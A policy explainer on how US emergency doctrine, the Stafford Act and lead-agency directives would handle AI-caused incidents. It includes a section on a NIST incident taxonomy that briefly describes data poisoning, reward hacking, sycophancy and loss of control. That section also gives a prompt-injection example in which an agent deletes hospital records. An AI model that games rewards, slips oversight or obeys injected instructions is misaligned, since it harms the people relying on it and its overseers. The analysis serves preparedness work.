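# AI incidents and the US National Response Framework

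## How US emergency planning works and what counts as an AI incident

The National Response Framework (NRF) is the federal government's guide to how the United States responds to disasters and emergencies. It covers hurricanes, epidemics, chemical spills and terrorist attacks in one document, on the theory that emergencies with very different causes leave people needing similar help. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, publishes it. Much of the money for large responses comes through a separate law, the Stafford Act, which lets the President release federal aid by declaring an emergency or a major disaster.

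Officials did not design the US emergency system with artificial intelligence in mind, but an AI system could cause an emergency if someone uses it to do harm or if it goes wrong while running something people depend on. How well the country would cope depends on what would trigger federal help, which agency would lead, who could stop the source of the harm, and who would pay.

### Local, state and federal roles

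The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) opens with a saying common among emergency managers, that disaster responses are "locally executed, state managed, and federally supported". A fire chief or police commander takes charge at the scene. If a town runs short of people or equipment, it asks its neighbors and county for help, then the state. The governor can call out the National Guard and borrow crews from other states under a mutual-aid compact. If that isn't enough, the governor asks the President for federal help, and FEMA's regional office handles the request. Local and state officials still direct their own response, and federal agencies supply what those officials ask for.

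FEMA owns little of what is needed to respond to a disaster. The Congressional Research Service compares it to a concierge for the rest of the government. If a state needs generators, FEMA issues a work order, called a mission assignment, directing another agency (here the Army Corps of Engineers) to provide them. Under a Stafford Act declaration, FEMA then repays that agency from a disaster fund. Without a declaration, agencies mostly work under their own legal powers and out of their own budgets, and one of them directs the federal response as lead federal agency. FEMA may still help if the President or the Secretary of Homeland Security asks it to coordinate. A House subcommittee counted 84 declared emergencies and major disasters for which FEMA provided assistance in 2023, and eleven deployments to undeclared ones over 2022 and 2023.

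### The framework, the plans and the annexes

The National Incident Management System (NIMS) gives responders common job titles, a common chain of command and common equipment categories, so that a crew from Oregon can join a response in Florida without lengthy explanations. As FEMA's *NIMS and NRF* explains, it applies to everything from traffic accidents to major disasters. The National Response Framework (NRF) builds on NIMS and describes who does what across the nation. According to FEMA's *National Planning Frameworks*, it is one of five national frameworks, and the other four deal with prevention, protection, mitigation and recovery.

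The NRF is doctrine, so it creates no new legal powers and provides no funding of its own. Officials can use parts of it at any time without formally activating it. FEMA first released it in 2008 and announced the current fourth edition in October 2019, after the hurricanes and wildfires of 2017 (FEMA, 2019). That edition puts more emphasis on businesses as partners in a response. Under it, responders should begin by stabilizing "community lifelines", services such as power, communications and medical care on which everything else depends.

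The framework sorts federal help into 15 Emergency Support Functions (ESFs). Each ESF groups agencies by the type of help they give and has a coordinating agency that convenes the others.

| ESF | Function | Typical work | Coordinating agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transportation | Assessing and reopening roads, ports and airspace | Department of Transportation |
| 2 | Communications | Restoring telephone and data networks | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
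| 3 | Public Works and Engineering | Emergency power, debris removal, urgent repairs | Army Corps of Engineers |
| 4 | Firefighting | Wildland, rural and urban fires | Forest Service and US Fire Administration |
| 5 | Information and Planning | Situation reports and response planning | FEMA |
| 6 | Mass Care, Emergency Assistance, Temporary Housing and Human Services | Shelter, food, help for displaced people | FEMA |
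| 7 | Logistics | Buying, storing and moving supplies | General Services Administration and FEMA |
| 8 | Public Health and Medical Services | Medical teams, supplies, disease control | Department of Health and Human Services |
| 9 | Search and Rescue | Finding and extracting survivors | FEMA |
| 10 | Oil and Hazardous Materials Response | Containing and cleaning up spills | Environmental Protection Agency |
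| 11 | Agriculture and Natural Resources | Food safety, animal and plant disease | Department of Agriculture |
| 12 | Energy | Restoring electricity and fuel supply | Department of Energy |
| 13 | Public Safety and Security | Reinforcing local police | Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives |
| 14 | Cross-Sector Business and Infrastructure | Working with companies and infrastructure owners | CISA |
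| 15 | External Affairs | Public information | Department of Homeland Security |

ESF #14 is the newest function in the table. Its number used to belong to long-term community recovery, and when the fourth edition appeared, the emergency-management consultant Timothy Riecker counted the change among the edition's two most notable (*A New National Response Framework*). ESF #14 may be the most useful function for AI, since private companies run nearly all the systems in question and the government uses it to talk to companies.

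Operational plans sit below the framework and turn these broad roles into tasks, sequences and numbers of people. These plans are also general, so when a hazard raises problems of its own, planners add an incident annex, a supplement that sets out the roles and decisions specific to that hazard. After a nuclear accident, for example, people have to predict where the radioactive plume will drift and advise on who should leave. An annex assigns these jobs because the general plan does not. The general plan still covers the rest, so people who flee the plume use the same shelters, under ESF #6, as people who flee a flood. Planners have written annexes for a number of hazards, but not for AI.

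### Why one plan covers every hazard

All-hazards planning is organized around the functions that most emergencies need, instead of around each cause. It began partly as a response to the spread of disaster responsibilities across the federal bureaucracy. The government improvised disaster aid until Congress passed the Disaster Relief Act of 1950, and for nearly three decades after that no single office coordinated it. In 1977 the National Governors' Association asked the President to put one director in charge of relief and preparedness for both natural and man-made disasters. President Jimmy Carter's reorganization plan created FEMA, which opened in April 1979. That July, Carter issued Executive Order 12148, which gave the agency a dual mission of emergency management and civil defense, and with it the all-hazards approach, as the Congressional Research Service recounts.

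Civil defense planners were preparing for a nuclear attack and their colleagues for floods and earthquakes, but both groups needed ways to warn the public, move people out of danger, house them, treat the injured and keep some sort of government running. The same warning system or stock of cots could serve either purpose. FEMA dates the spread of this integrated approach among emergency managers to the early 1980s. *Principles of Emergency Management* (2007), from the International Association of Emergency Managers, calls on managers to take into account all hazards, all phases, all stakeholders and all impacts.

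A general plan is also useful because nobody may know the cause of an emergency in the first hours. The fire department responds to a collapsed building or a citywide blackout without waiting to learn what caused it. If responders could use a plan only after a correct diagnosis, they would not have it when they needed it most. Planners cannot list every hazard in advance either, and a general plan provides some cover against the ones nobody thought of.

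Causes still matter, which is why there are annexes. The claim is that most of the work is common to most emergencies and that planners can add the rest for each hazard. How much they need to add for AI depends on what counts as an AI incident.

### Two kinds of AI incident

In 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, began working out what counts as an AI incident. Under the administration's AI Action Plan, NIST was to work with industry so that standards, response frameworks and response teams would account for AI. The plan's wording favored adding AI to existing incident response doctrine over creating a new one. At a workshop on May 14, two NIST officials proposed dividing incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm that AI systems cause (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*).

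An **AI cybersecurity incident** is an attack on an AI system. The working definition, taken from a playbook by a government and industry cyber defense partnership, covers any occurrence that unlawfully endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enables, or of the information stored on them. One example is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds corrupted records to a model's training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Theft of a model also counts.

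An **AI-induced incident** is one in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm other than through a breach of its security. Raunak and Cihon divide these incidents into misuse and malfunction. A foreign government that runs offensive cyber operations through several accounts with an AI provider is misusing a working system. Raunak and Cihon's list of malfunctions includes an AI system failing while it operates critical infrastructure, flattery that encourages a user's delusions, and "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. Loss of control, in which human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous AI system, is not on the list by name but would presumably count as a malfunction.

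Some incidents are hard to categorize. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email that an AI agent will read. If the agent obeys and deletes a hospital's patient records, the AI is both the target of the attack and the cause of the harm. Under the working definitions, this still seems to be a cybersecurity incident, because the AI-induced category excludes harm that comes from compromised security. If the agent had deleted the records through its own error, the incident would be AI-induced. The distinction matters a good deal for repairing the agent but very little for the emergency room, which has lost the same records either way.

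In cybersecurity, "incident response" means what an organization does about its own compromised or faulty systems, the subject of a well-known NIST guide, while in emergency management it means help for the public. The existing resources that Raunak and Cihon presented to the workshop were guides to cybersecurity and to AI incidents, and did not include the NRF. Their categories also have no minimum size, so a chatbot's hallucination and a power grid failure can both qualify, although the officials suggested limiting the harms, for example to those affecting national security and public safety. NIST plans to begin with two workstreams, one to update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI and the other to produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction. The officials left open whether existing guidance suffices.

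### The case that the system already covers AI

Emergency managers have a good reason to say that the National Response Framework already covers AI incidents. Suppose an AI system that balances supply and demand on a regional power grid fails in January and blacks out two states. Utilities and the Department of Energy work on the grid under Emergency Support Function #12. The Army Corps of Engineers brings generators to hospitals. FEMA supports shelters for people without heat, the Department of Health and Human Services looks after patients who depend on electrical equipment at home, and CISA keeps in touch with the companies involved. A family in a cold house needs the same help whether software or ice caused the blackout. All of these responders could do their jobs for several days before an engineer discovered that AI was involved.

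The law is broad enough as well, at least in its general definitions. GovInfo, the government's publication service, carries the federal definition of a "catastrophic incident", which takes in any natural disaster, act of terrorism "or other man-made disaster" that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption. The disruption may affect infrastructure, the economy, government functions or even national morale. An AI system that brought down the banks for a week could meet that description without breaking a window. (It does not follow that the Stafford Act would pay, since that law has narrower definitions of its own.)

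FEMA also has a record of taking on jobs outside its usual work. Deanne Criswell, who led the agency until January 2025, said others kept calling on it in undeclared incidents because its staff know how to get many organizations working together. That skill does not depend on the hazard. On this view, a special plan for AI would move the country back toward the scattered arrangements of the 1970s and take up time that could go to planning for floods and fires.

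This argument seems right about consequence management, which means dealing with an incident's effects on people and services, but it is weaker on stopping the source of the harm. FEMA doesn't have to stop a hurricane, because the storm passes on its own and responders can then get to work. Some other sources do have to be stopped, and the table of functions covers a few of them. Under ESF #4, crews put out fires, and under ESF #10, the Environmental Protection Agency and its partners contain spills. In those cases the government has trained people, equipment, legal authority and a physical place to send them. A faulty or misused AI model may run as thousands of copies in data centers in several states or countries. The people best able to shut it off work for the company that runs it, and if the company has published the model for anyone to download, perhaps nobody can. No ESF assigns an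 agency to stop such a system. Separate federal arrangements for significant cyber incidents fill part of the gap, but they fit best when there is an attacker to pursue.

How well all-hazards planning works therefore depends heavily on whether the AI system fails once or keeps failing. In the blackout example, if the utility's engineers remove the faulty software on the first day, all-hazards planning handles nearly everything that remains. But if the same software is running forty other grids and nobody has the authority to make their operators remove it, the shelters and generators only address the first of a series of blackouts.

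### The doctrine in late 2026

The argument from all-hazards planning assumes that such planning will continue, and the current administration has put that in doubt. On March 18, 2025, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), which opens with the principle that states, localities and even individuals should take charge of preparedness, with the federal government in a supporting role. Trump ordered the national security adviser to review critical-infrastructure policy within 180 days and recommend a shift from an all-hazards approach to a "risk-informed" one. He gave the adviser 240 days for preparedness and response policy, which includes the NRF, with an instruction to move away from an all-hazards approach there too. The Secretary of Homeland Security had a year to propose changes to the government's lists of functions, including the ESFs.

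The order also called for a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*. *White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness*, from the National Association of Counties (NACo), describes the strategy's focus on risk-informed investment as a replacement for the traditional all-hazards approach. NACo adds that the order itself only produces recommendations and shifts no duties or costs to states and counties.

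A risk-informed approach could help or hurt planning for AI incidents, and it is hard to say which. Officials would presumably rank hazards by likelihood and damage and plan for the worst of them. AI might get the dedicated plan it now lacks if it ranked high. But if it ranked low or went unranked, the country would have weakened the general plan that would otherwise have covered it. The order provided for a National Risk Register of "natural and malign" risks to infrastructure, and an AI system that malfunctions without anyone intending harm does not clearly fit either category.

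The deadlines for the strategy and the reviews passed between June and November 2025. It is unclear how far the reviewers got, and their work has not visibly changed the NRF. In June 2026, NRC's *National Response Framework*, a page on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, still described the fourth edition, and no fifth edition appears to have come out since. (FEMA's website dates its 2019 announcement of the fourth edition to January 2025, which can make that edition look newer than it is.) The formal doctrine is therefore still the seven-year-old, all-hazards framework that the president has ordered replaced.

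FEMA may change sooner than the framework does. President Trump has suggested dissolving the agency in its current form, and a council he appointed to review it delivered its final report on May 7, 2026. FEMA (2026) summarized the recommendations as empowering state, local, tribal and territorial governments to take control of their own disaster management and recovery. According to the Congressional Research Service, members of Congress have introduced some bills that would make FEMA an independent cabinet-level agency with larger programs, and others that would abolish it and send states the money as block grants.

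Most recently, FEMA gained an administrator who has argued for a smaller mission. Cameron Hamilton ran the agency on an acting basis in early 2025, lost the post that May, and returned as administrator after Senate confirmation, which FEMA (2026) announced on August 10, 2026. In a March 2025 speech that FEMA published, Hamilton complained that the agency had become a "catch-all" and had taken on work outside its authorities and original purpose. Hamilton was plausibly referring in part to the eleven deployments to undeclared incidents, which people who hope FEMA could handle an AI emergency may see as proof of its versatility.

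In late September 2026, Hamilton issued a memorandum that redefined emergency management as "the strategic coordination of emergency services to protect life, property ..." (Gardner, 2026, *A Redefinition of "Emergency Management" Could Upend FEMA's Mission*). Congress's definition, in section 701(7) of title 6 of the US Code, is much broader. It defines emergency management as the governmental function that coordinates and integrates all activities needed to build and maintain the capability to prepare for, protect against, respond to, recover from or mitigate "threatened or actual" disasters, including acts of terrorism and other man-made disasters (USLegal, *Emergency Management Law and Legal Definition*).

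An administrator's memorandum cannot amend a statute, so the wider definition remains the law, but the memorandum can change what FEMA's staff spend their time on. Hamilton's definition names no causes, so it does not exclude AI, and it would cover the blackout response described above. It mentions only coordinating emergency services, however, and omits the work that comes before an emergency. The statute plainly covers planning for a kind of disaster that has not yet happened, because it refers to threatened disasters and to building capability. Under Hamilton's definition, an official who wanted to draft an AI annex would find the work harder to justify.

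In October Hamilton told states to prepare to handle disasters on their own, according to Common Dreams' openly hostile article *'Batshit Insane'* (2026). That may be reasonable advice for a tornado, because a state that has lost its equipment can usually borrow from a neighbor that the storm missed. Mutual aid works less well when the same software fails in every state at once.

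## Which disasters the Stafford Act covers

The Stafford Act defines emergencies and major disasters separately. Neither definition mentions software or depends on whether anyone meant to cause harm, so both apply in the same way whether an AI system malfunctioned or an attacker tampered with it. How they apply depends heavily on whether the incident caused a fire, flood or explosion.

### How Congress narrowed the definition of a major disaster

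The Stafford Act began as the Disaster Relief Act of 1974. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 1974 definitions of "emergency" and "major disaster" opened with the same list of events, which ran from hurricanes to fires and explosions and ended with "or other catastrophe". An event counted as an emergency if states needed federal help to save lives, protect property and public health, or avert a disaster. It counted as a major disaster if the President found the damage severe enough to justify the fuller aid available for major disasters. A collapse of the banking system could in principle have qualified as either.

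President Jimmy Carter twice declared emergencies that tested the limits of this wording. The first was in August 1978 at Love Canal, New York, a disused canal that had become a chemical dump. Its owner had covered it with earth and sold it to the city, and about 100 homes and a school were built there. After record rainfall in 1978, waste drums surfaced and pools of chemicals appeared in yards and basements. The second was in 1980, when thousands of boats brought Cuban refugees from the port of Mariel to Florida. Congress had just passed a law specifically for refugees, but FEMA's general counsel, George Jett, told senators that it had limitations and that officials had thought carefully before turning to disaster law.

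Some senators and auditors remained uneasy about the two decisions. Lowell Dodge of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, testified that they had "stirred considerable controversy" over whether the law covered catastrophes that were not natural. His office wanted Congress to settle the question. A bill then before the Senate would have limited major disasters to natural ones and let the President declare an emergency for any type of catastrophe. Dodge took the emergency provision to cover "social, economic, or other manmade phenomena".

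In 1988 Congress did roughly what that bill proposed and renamed the law the Stafford Act. Congress dropped the words "other catastrophe" from the definition of a major disaster, which became any natural catastrophe or, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion", that the President finds severe enough. It also removed the list of events from the definition of an emergency, which became "any occasion or instance" on which the President determines that states need federal help to save lives, protect property and public health and safety, or lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe. Both definitions are still in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code.

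Congress therefore widened the emergency category and narrowed the major disaster category. Dodge's testimony is decent evidence that the emergency category was meant to cover economic and man-made problems, although Dodge was describing an earlier draft, and the wording that passed is different. The definition of a major disaster is also somewhat flexible, because its list of natural catastrophes is only illustrative, and in 2020 it was read broadly enough to include COVID-19. It is hard to see how it could include a software failure. In 1987, a governor whose state had lost its payment systems could have argued for major disaster aid on grounds that are no longer available.

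### What Presidents have approved and refused

The first hard case under the new wording came within months, when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska on March 24, 1989, and spilled roughly 11 million gallons of crude oil. Alaska asked for a declaration, and President George H. W. Bush denied the request for an emergency. John Devens, the mayor of Valdez, told a House subcommittee that a declaration was available for a natural disaster but not a man-made one. He was nearly right about major disasters but wrong about emergencies, for which Congress had just removed any such limit. The text plainly allowed an emergency declaration, though Bush may have had other reasons to deny it, such as the separate arrangements for oil spills.

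After the bombing of the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City in April 1995, President Bill Clinton declared an emergency and then a major disaster. The Stafford Act allowed the major disaster declaration because it covers explosions, whoever causes them. The Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Assistance and Acts of Terrorism* (2023) says that an attack without fire or explosion, such as a mass shooting or a chemical gas attack, might not qualify. When a gunman attacked the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016, Florida's governor asked for an emergency declaration and FEMA denied the request.

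Even an explosion does not guarantee a major disaster declaration. President Clinton denied New York's request for one after TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. The old, broader wording did not guarantee a declaration either. President Carter turned down Missouri's request during the 1980 heat wave, which killed more than a thousand people across the country.

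The clearest ruling on the text concerned contaminated water in Flint, Michigan. In January 2016 FEMA rejected Governor Rick Snyder's request for a major disaster declaration, and then an appeal, saying the contamination did not meet the definition. President Barack Obama declared an emergency instead. Of these cases, Flint is probably the best guide to how lawyers would treat an AI incident, because a man-made failure harmed people through a public service without destroying buildings.

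In August 2003 a power failure spread across the Northeast and Midwest, partly because a software fault had disabled the alarms in an Ohio utility's control room. Although no storm caused the blackout, President George W. Bush declared an emergency for New York, which suggests that a blackout caused by an AI system could also qualify for an emergency declaration.

The best-known attempt to get a federal disaster designation for a cyberattack was Baltimore's. In May 2019, after ransomware disabled much of the city's government, the mayor and the city council president pushed for a designation to help pay for the recovery. Baltimore did not get one. A city cannot apply on its own in any case; the governor has to make the request.

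### From the governor's request to the President's decision

Few emergencies lead to a request to the President. In fiscal year 2025, state and local authorities managed 28,469 incidents, governors made 439 declarations under state law, and the President declared 61 major disasters, according to figures collected in *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (Stienstra, Horn and colleagues, 2026).

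The governor or tribal chief executive must first activate the state's or tribe's emergency plan. For a major disaster, local, state and FEMA officials then usually survey the damage together, which can take weeks. The governor generally has 30 days from the incident to send a request explaining why the state cannot cope alone. FEMA's regional office analyzes the request, headquarters makes a recommendation, and the President alone decides. A governor who is refused can appeal once, within 30 days.

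An emergency declaration can be much quicker because it requires no joint damage survey and the President can issue it before any damage occurs. Puerto Rico received one two days before Hurricane Maria made landfall in 2017. In principle, a governor who learned that a faulty model was running the state's water plants could also request one early, since the definition of an emergency covers averting the threat of a catastrophe.

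Section 501(b) of the act lets the President declare an emergency without a request if the problem is primarily a federal responsibility. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to and Recovering from Major Disasters and Emergencies* (2023) gives the Oklahoma City bombing and the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* as examples, both of which involved federal property. President Donald Trump used the same section for COVID-19 in March 2020, arguing that the pandemic had begun abroad, affected interstate and foreign commerce, and required coordination that only the federal government could provide. A President could make much the same argument about an AI system failing in thirty states at once. Section 501(b) may well be the most natural basis for a Stafford Act declaration in a large AI incident, because thirty governors would not each have to prove that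 their states cannot cope.

Section 503 caps emergency aid at $5 million for a single emergency, which is very little for a state. The President can exceed the cap after finding that lives, property or public health and safety are still at immediate risk and that the necessary help will not otherwise arrive in time. The President must then report to Congress.

### How FEMA measures damage

For a major disaster, the size of the damage matters as well as its type. FEMA decides whether to recommend aid to governments mainly by cost per resident. For fiscal year 2026, it expects a state to bear $1.94 per person, and a county $4.86, before it will normally do so. The costs that count are for clearing debris, protecting people during the emergency (through evacuation and shelter, for example), and making repairs not covered by insurance to public and nonprofit buildings and equipment.

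Stienstra and colleagues examine a winter storm that hit Delaware in February 2026. Officials found $4,037,306 in eligible costs, or $4.08 for each of the state's 989,948 residents, well above $1.94. The cost per person was $10.58 in Sussex County, $6.54 in Kent and $0.50 in New Castle. On May 29, President Trump declared a major disaster that opened this aid to Sussex and Kent but not to New Castle.

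For aid to households, FEMA divides the grants it expects to pay by the state's taxable resources in millions of dollars. For the August 2025 flooding in Wisconsin, that was $33,142,889 divided by 461,100, or about 72. Between 2008 and 2016, 85 percent of requests that scored above 25 succeeded, compared with 10 percent of those that scored below 10. The expected grants depend heavily on uninsured damage to homes and belongings. FEMA also considers casualties and unemployment, but gives them less weight.

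An AI incident could do great harm and still score close to zero on both measures. Suppose a state of ten million people loses $2 billion in business because its payment systems stop working. The state would need $19.4 million in eligible costs to reach the statewide indicator, but none of the $2 billion would count, because no public building is damaged and private companies bear the loss. The state could count only what it spent on protecting people. FEMA does not have to apply these indicators to an emergency declaration, which is another reason an AI incident would probably lead to that kind of declaration.

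The two declarations release different kinds of aid, as the Congressional Research Service and its terrorism report describe:

| Type of aid | Emergency | Major disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Debris removal and emergency protection of the public | Yes | Yes |
| Repair of public and eligible nonprofit facilities | No | Yes |
| Grants to households for housing and other needs | Yes | Yes |
| Crisis counseling | Yes | Yes |
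| Disaster unemployment and legal aid | No | Yes |
| Grants to reduce damage from future disasters | No | Yes |
| Small Business Administration (SBA) disaster loans | Usually nonprofits only | Businesses and households too, if household aid is approved |

A "yes" means that the President may authorize the aid, but a declaration often includes only some of the aid listed. For-profit businesses are not eligible for FEMA's grants under either heading. Nothing on the list gives FEMA the power to make a company switch off an AI system.

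### Four AI failures under the act

Take the same state of ten million people, and suppose that AI systems cause four different kinds of trouble there.

If an AI system that controls reactor pressure makes an error and a chemical plant explodes, the president can declare a major disaster, because the definition covers explosions of any cause. The aid fits the need well if the blast has wrecked the surrounding town. Households can get grants, the town can rebuild its school and water system, and people who have lost their jobs can claim disaster unemployment assistance. But the company has to rebuild the plant with its own funds or insurance. If nearly all the damage is on the company's site, the public costs may fall well short of $19.4 million, so FEMA could recommend a refusal even if people have died.

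Suppose an AI system that balances the grid fails in January, causing a two-week blackout but no fire or flood. If ice had brought down the lines, the governor could ask for a major disaster declaration, since a winter storm is a natural catastrophe. Because software caused the blackout, only an emergency declaration is available. That would cover much of the immediate work, including hospital generators, shelters, food and water, though the President would surely have to exceed the $5 million cap. It would not be enough for the recovery. A town that owns its power utility would get nothing to repair damaged equipment, and workers who had lost two weeks' pay could not claim disaster unemployment assistance. A restaurant with a freezer full of spoiled food would depend on the SBA's administrator making a separate declaration under the agency's own law, which can make loans available to businesses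 when the Stafford Act does not.

The response plans would treat the two blackouts alike, but the Stafford Act treats them differently. All-hazards planning covers the response, but Congress has never created a way to pay for recovery from all hazards.

**A week without card payments.** An AI agent at a payments company corrupts the system that authorizes transactions, and cards stop working across the country. This could not be a major disaster, because there is no fire, flood or explosion. The Act's text could allow an emergency declaration, especially given Dodge's remark about economic phenomena, but a governor would have to show that the failure threatened lives, property, or public health and safety. That would be hard on the first day and easier by the fifth, when people without cash could not buy insulin or fuel. FEMA could then send food and water, but people would need a working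 payment system or some way to get cash, which the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the banks are better placed to provide. Household grants would be of limited use to people who have money but can't spend it.

**Corrupted hospital records.** An AI system that summarizes patients' charts has been altering medication doses in hospitals across the state, and doctors can no longer trust the records. This would not qualify as a major disaster either, for the reason FEMA gave over Flint. It could qualify as an emergency if patients are in danger and the state cannot cope. The most urgent need is to treat patients safely, and federal medical teams could help hospitals do that, perhaps using paper records. An emergency declaration would do little to help hospitals rebuild their electronic records, because it does not pay for permanent repairs. That limit would apply even to a county hospital, which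 could argue that its records system is a public facility because the definition includes any public "building, structure, or system". Nonprofit hospitals are also eligible institutions, but for-profit hospitals are not. The Secretary of Health and Human Services could also declare a public health emergency under a different law.

The president could thus arguably declare an emergency in every case, but only the explosion could qualify as a major disaster. The aid is least suited to damage to data or to trust in a system, because Congress wrote the act around physical things that people can rebuild.

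Congress could restore "other catastrophe", or something like it, to the definition of a major disaster. The Congressional Research Service sets out the same debate about terrorism. Congress could add attacks without fire or explosion to the definition, have FEMA use additional measures of harm, or extend more household aid and SBA loans to emergencies. Opponents reply that state governments and insurers should pay if damage to public infrastructure is limited, and that an emergency declaration is available anyway. This argument is reasonable for an incident at one hospital, or for a shooting whose costs a state can absorb. It is weaker for a nationwide failure of payments or power, where the losses would be vast but outside the categories FEMA measures. Extending unemployment aid and business loans to emergencies looks like the better fix for AI, since it would help people who had lost income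 without requiring Congress to define an AI disaster.

### Fewer declarations since 2025

Federal policy is moving toward giving aid for fewer disasters. In May 2026, President Trump's FEMA Review Council recommended raising the cost thresholds for public aid to account for inflation. The Government Accountability Office and FEMA itself had both found the thresholds too low, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026).

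The council also wants FEMA to pay each state a lump sum up front, using a formula based on the characteristics of the hazard and the number of people affected. FEMA now reimburses governments for rebuilding after it has assessed the damage site by site. The new formula would presumably depend on records of what past storms and earthquakes cost. Nobody has such records for AI incidents, so it is unclear how FEMA would calculate the sum.

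The council would replace several kinds of household aid with a single payment to survivors whose homes are uninhabitable. Critics worry that people with intact homes would lose help with funeral or medical costs. Of the four examples above, some families would still qualify for a payment after the explosion, and some might after a January blackout. Patients harmed by corrupted records would probably get nothing. States would take over more of the longer-term housing work. Kevin Guthrie, a council member and Florida's emergency management director, told them to "figure it out", according to WTOP's *Trump appointed FEMA Review Council proposes sweeping changes to federal disaster support* (2026).

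The administration could change the criteria for a major disaster by itself. Much of the grant restructuring would probably require legislation, and the council suggested phasing in its recommendations over two to three years. But according to Texas Appleseed's *FEMA Review Council Report*, the council pointed out that the President can apply a higher bar without waiting for any of this. Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under President Obama, thinks this is already happening. In States Newsroom's *FEMA is off the chopping block* (2026), he said the administration clearly wanted higher thresholds "even if they haven't formally changed the numbers". Stienstra and colleagues also find that, since January 2025, requests above the published indicators have not consistently succeeded.

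The reasons some requests fail are disputed. Politico found in March 2026 that Trump had approved 89 percent of requests from Republican-led states and 23 percent from Democratic-led ones, States Newsroom reported. An Associated Press analysis in July, published in Scripps News' *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026), also found that denials fell disproportionately on Democratic-led states, and that approvals were taking longer. Fugate said part of the gap arose because many of the rejected requests were for snow, which the administration does not want to pay for, and many snowy states have Democratic leaders. Snow might explain some of a gap that wide, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

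On October 20, Hamilton told the states that each must have the financial reserves to begin recovery without waiting for a federal declaration, according to Politico's account of a recording, quoted in Miller (2026), *FEMA chief tells states to prepare to go it alone on disasters*. He hoped for a future in which "we wouldn't require as many disasters", meaning presidential declarations. He said changes could begin within six months, although the administration had not publicly announced any.

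States will struggle to build those reserves so quickly. Tennessee's governor proposed a $100 million fund this year to help communities whose disasters don't qualify for federal aid, and legislators approved $44.2 million. Lynn Budd, who heads the national association of state emergency managers, told States Newsroom that states need more time and that the White House has never really explained its refusals.

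For AI incidents, this change in attitude may matter more than the proposed thresholds, because an emergency declaration, the only kind available in most such incidents, depends almost entirely on the President's judgment. Fugate had not seen the administration refuse a declaration for a catastrophic disaster, only for "smaller marginal" ones. If that holds, a national payments failure would probably get a declaration, but a governor whose state had unreliable records in a few dozen hospitals would have a much harder time getting one.

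## Deepwater Horizon and East Palestine: federal response without a disaster declaration

According to the Congressional Research Service, FEMA wrote the current National Response Framework (NRF) assuming that most incidents needing a coordinated national response will never receive a Stafford Act declaration. An AI incident would probably begin without a declaration and might well never receive one, because few of the Act's provisions fit such an incident.

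Two presidential directives govern the choice of lead agency. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the 2023 train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, are useful comparisons for AI incidents because in both, a company's technology caused the harm and the government had to work through the company to deal with it.

### How the government picks a leader

Robert Roller, a planning chief at FEMA, wrote in *Domestic Preparedness* that the laws giving each department its emergency powers also limit those powers, so one cabinet secretary cannot direct the work of another. FEMA can direct other departments through mission assignments, but only under a Stafford Act declaration.

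The response to the anthrax letters of October 2001, which killed five people and contaminated Senate offices, was poorly coordinated. The federal plan for terrorism put the FBI in charge of the crisis and FEMA in charge of the consequences, but hardly anyone at the scene was following it. The Capitol Police managed the Senate's response without a command structure for the first couple of days, and eventually hired an outside consultant as incident commander. When Senator Barbara Mikulski asked at a hearing who was in charge of the decontamination, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) named the Office of Homeland Security, then added that local officials had control on site.

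Bush's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5* (2003) gave the coordinating job to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Under Directive 5, the Secretary must coordinate federal resources in an emergency if any one of four conditions applies:

- A federal agency acting under its own authority has asked for the Secretary's help.
- State and local authorities are overwhelmed and have asked for federal assistance.
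- More than one federal agency has become substantially involved.
- The President has told the Secretary to take charge.

A serious AI incident would meet at least one of these conditions almost immediately. If a faulty AI system blacked out two states, the Departments of Energy and Health and Human Services would be substantially involved within a day. No one would have to show that a fire or flood had occurred or calculate the damage per resident.

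Directive 5 is easy to trigger, but it gives the Secretary little power. It does not change any other agency's legal authority, and, as Roller points out, the Secretary cannot use it to issue mission assignments or direct other departments. Under the directive, the Secretary coordinates with private companies on planning, training and exercises, but has no power to tell them what to do.

Directive 5 also caused confusion. During Hurricane Katrina in 2005, one official reported to the Secretary of Homeland Security and another, appointed under the Stafford Act, reported to the President. The official review named conflict between the two roles as a significant contributor to the loss of life. In the 2009 flu pandemic, the Secretary of Homeland Security acted as spokesperson while the Department of Health and Human Services held the legal powers, and the chain of command was again unclear.

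President Barack Obama took a different approach in Presidential Policy Directive 44, which he signed in November 2016. The idea behind Directive 44 is that the agency with the most legal authority over a type of incident should lead the response to it. The President can designate this lead federal agency, or the agencies involved can agree on one among themselves. The lead agency then appoints a senior official to set objectives, look for gaps, work with states and companies, and speak to the public. Directive 44 does not apply to incidents with a Stafford Act declaration, and it creates no new powers. (For several years the government also gave copies to only a few agencies, so some of the officials who were supposed to follow it could not read it.)

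Responding without a disaster declaration works well when a statute designates one lead agency, as it does for oil spills. For AI incidents, the lead agency under existing statutes depends on what the AI system has damaged. The Treasury would presumably lead if an AI agent brought down card payments. But if one model were failing in hospitals, power grids and banks at the same time, at least three departments could reasonably claim to lead, and none of them would have general authority over the company that built the model. The President could quickly decide who leads, but several days might pass before anyone asked, because each department would be treating the failure in its own sector as a separate problem.

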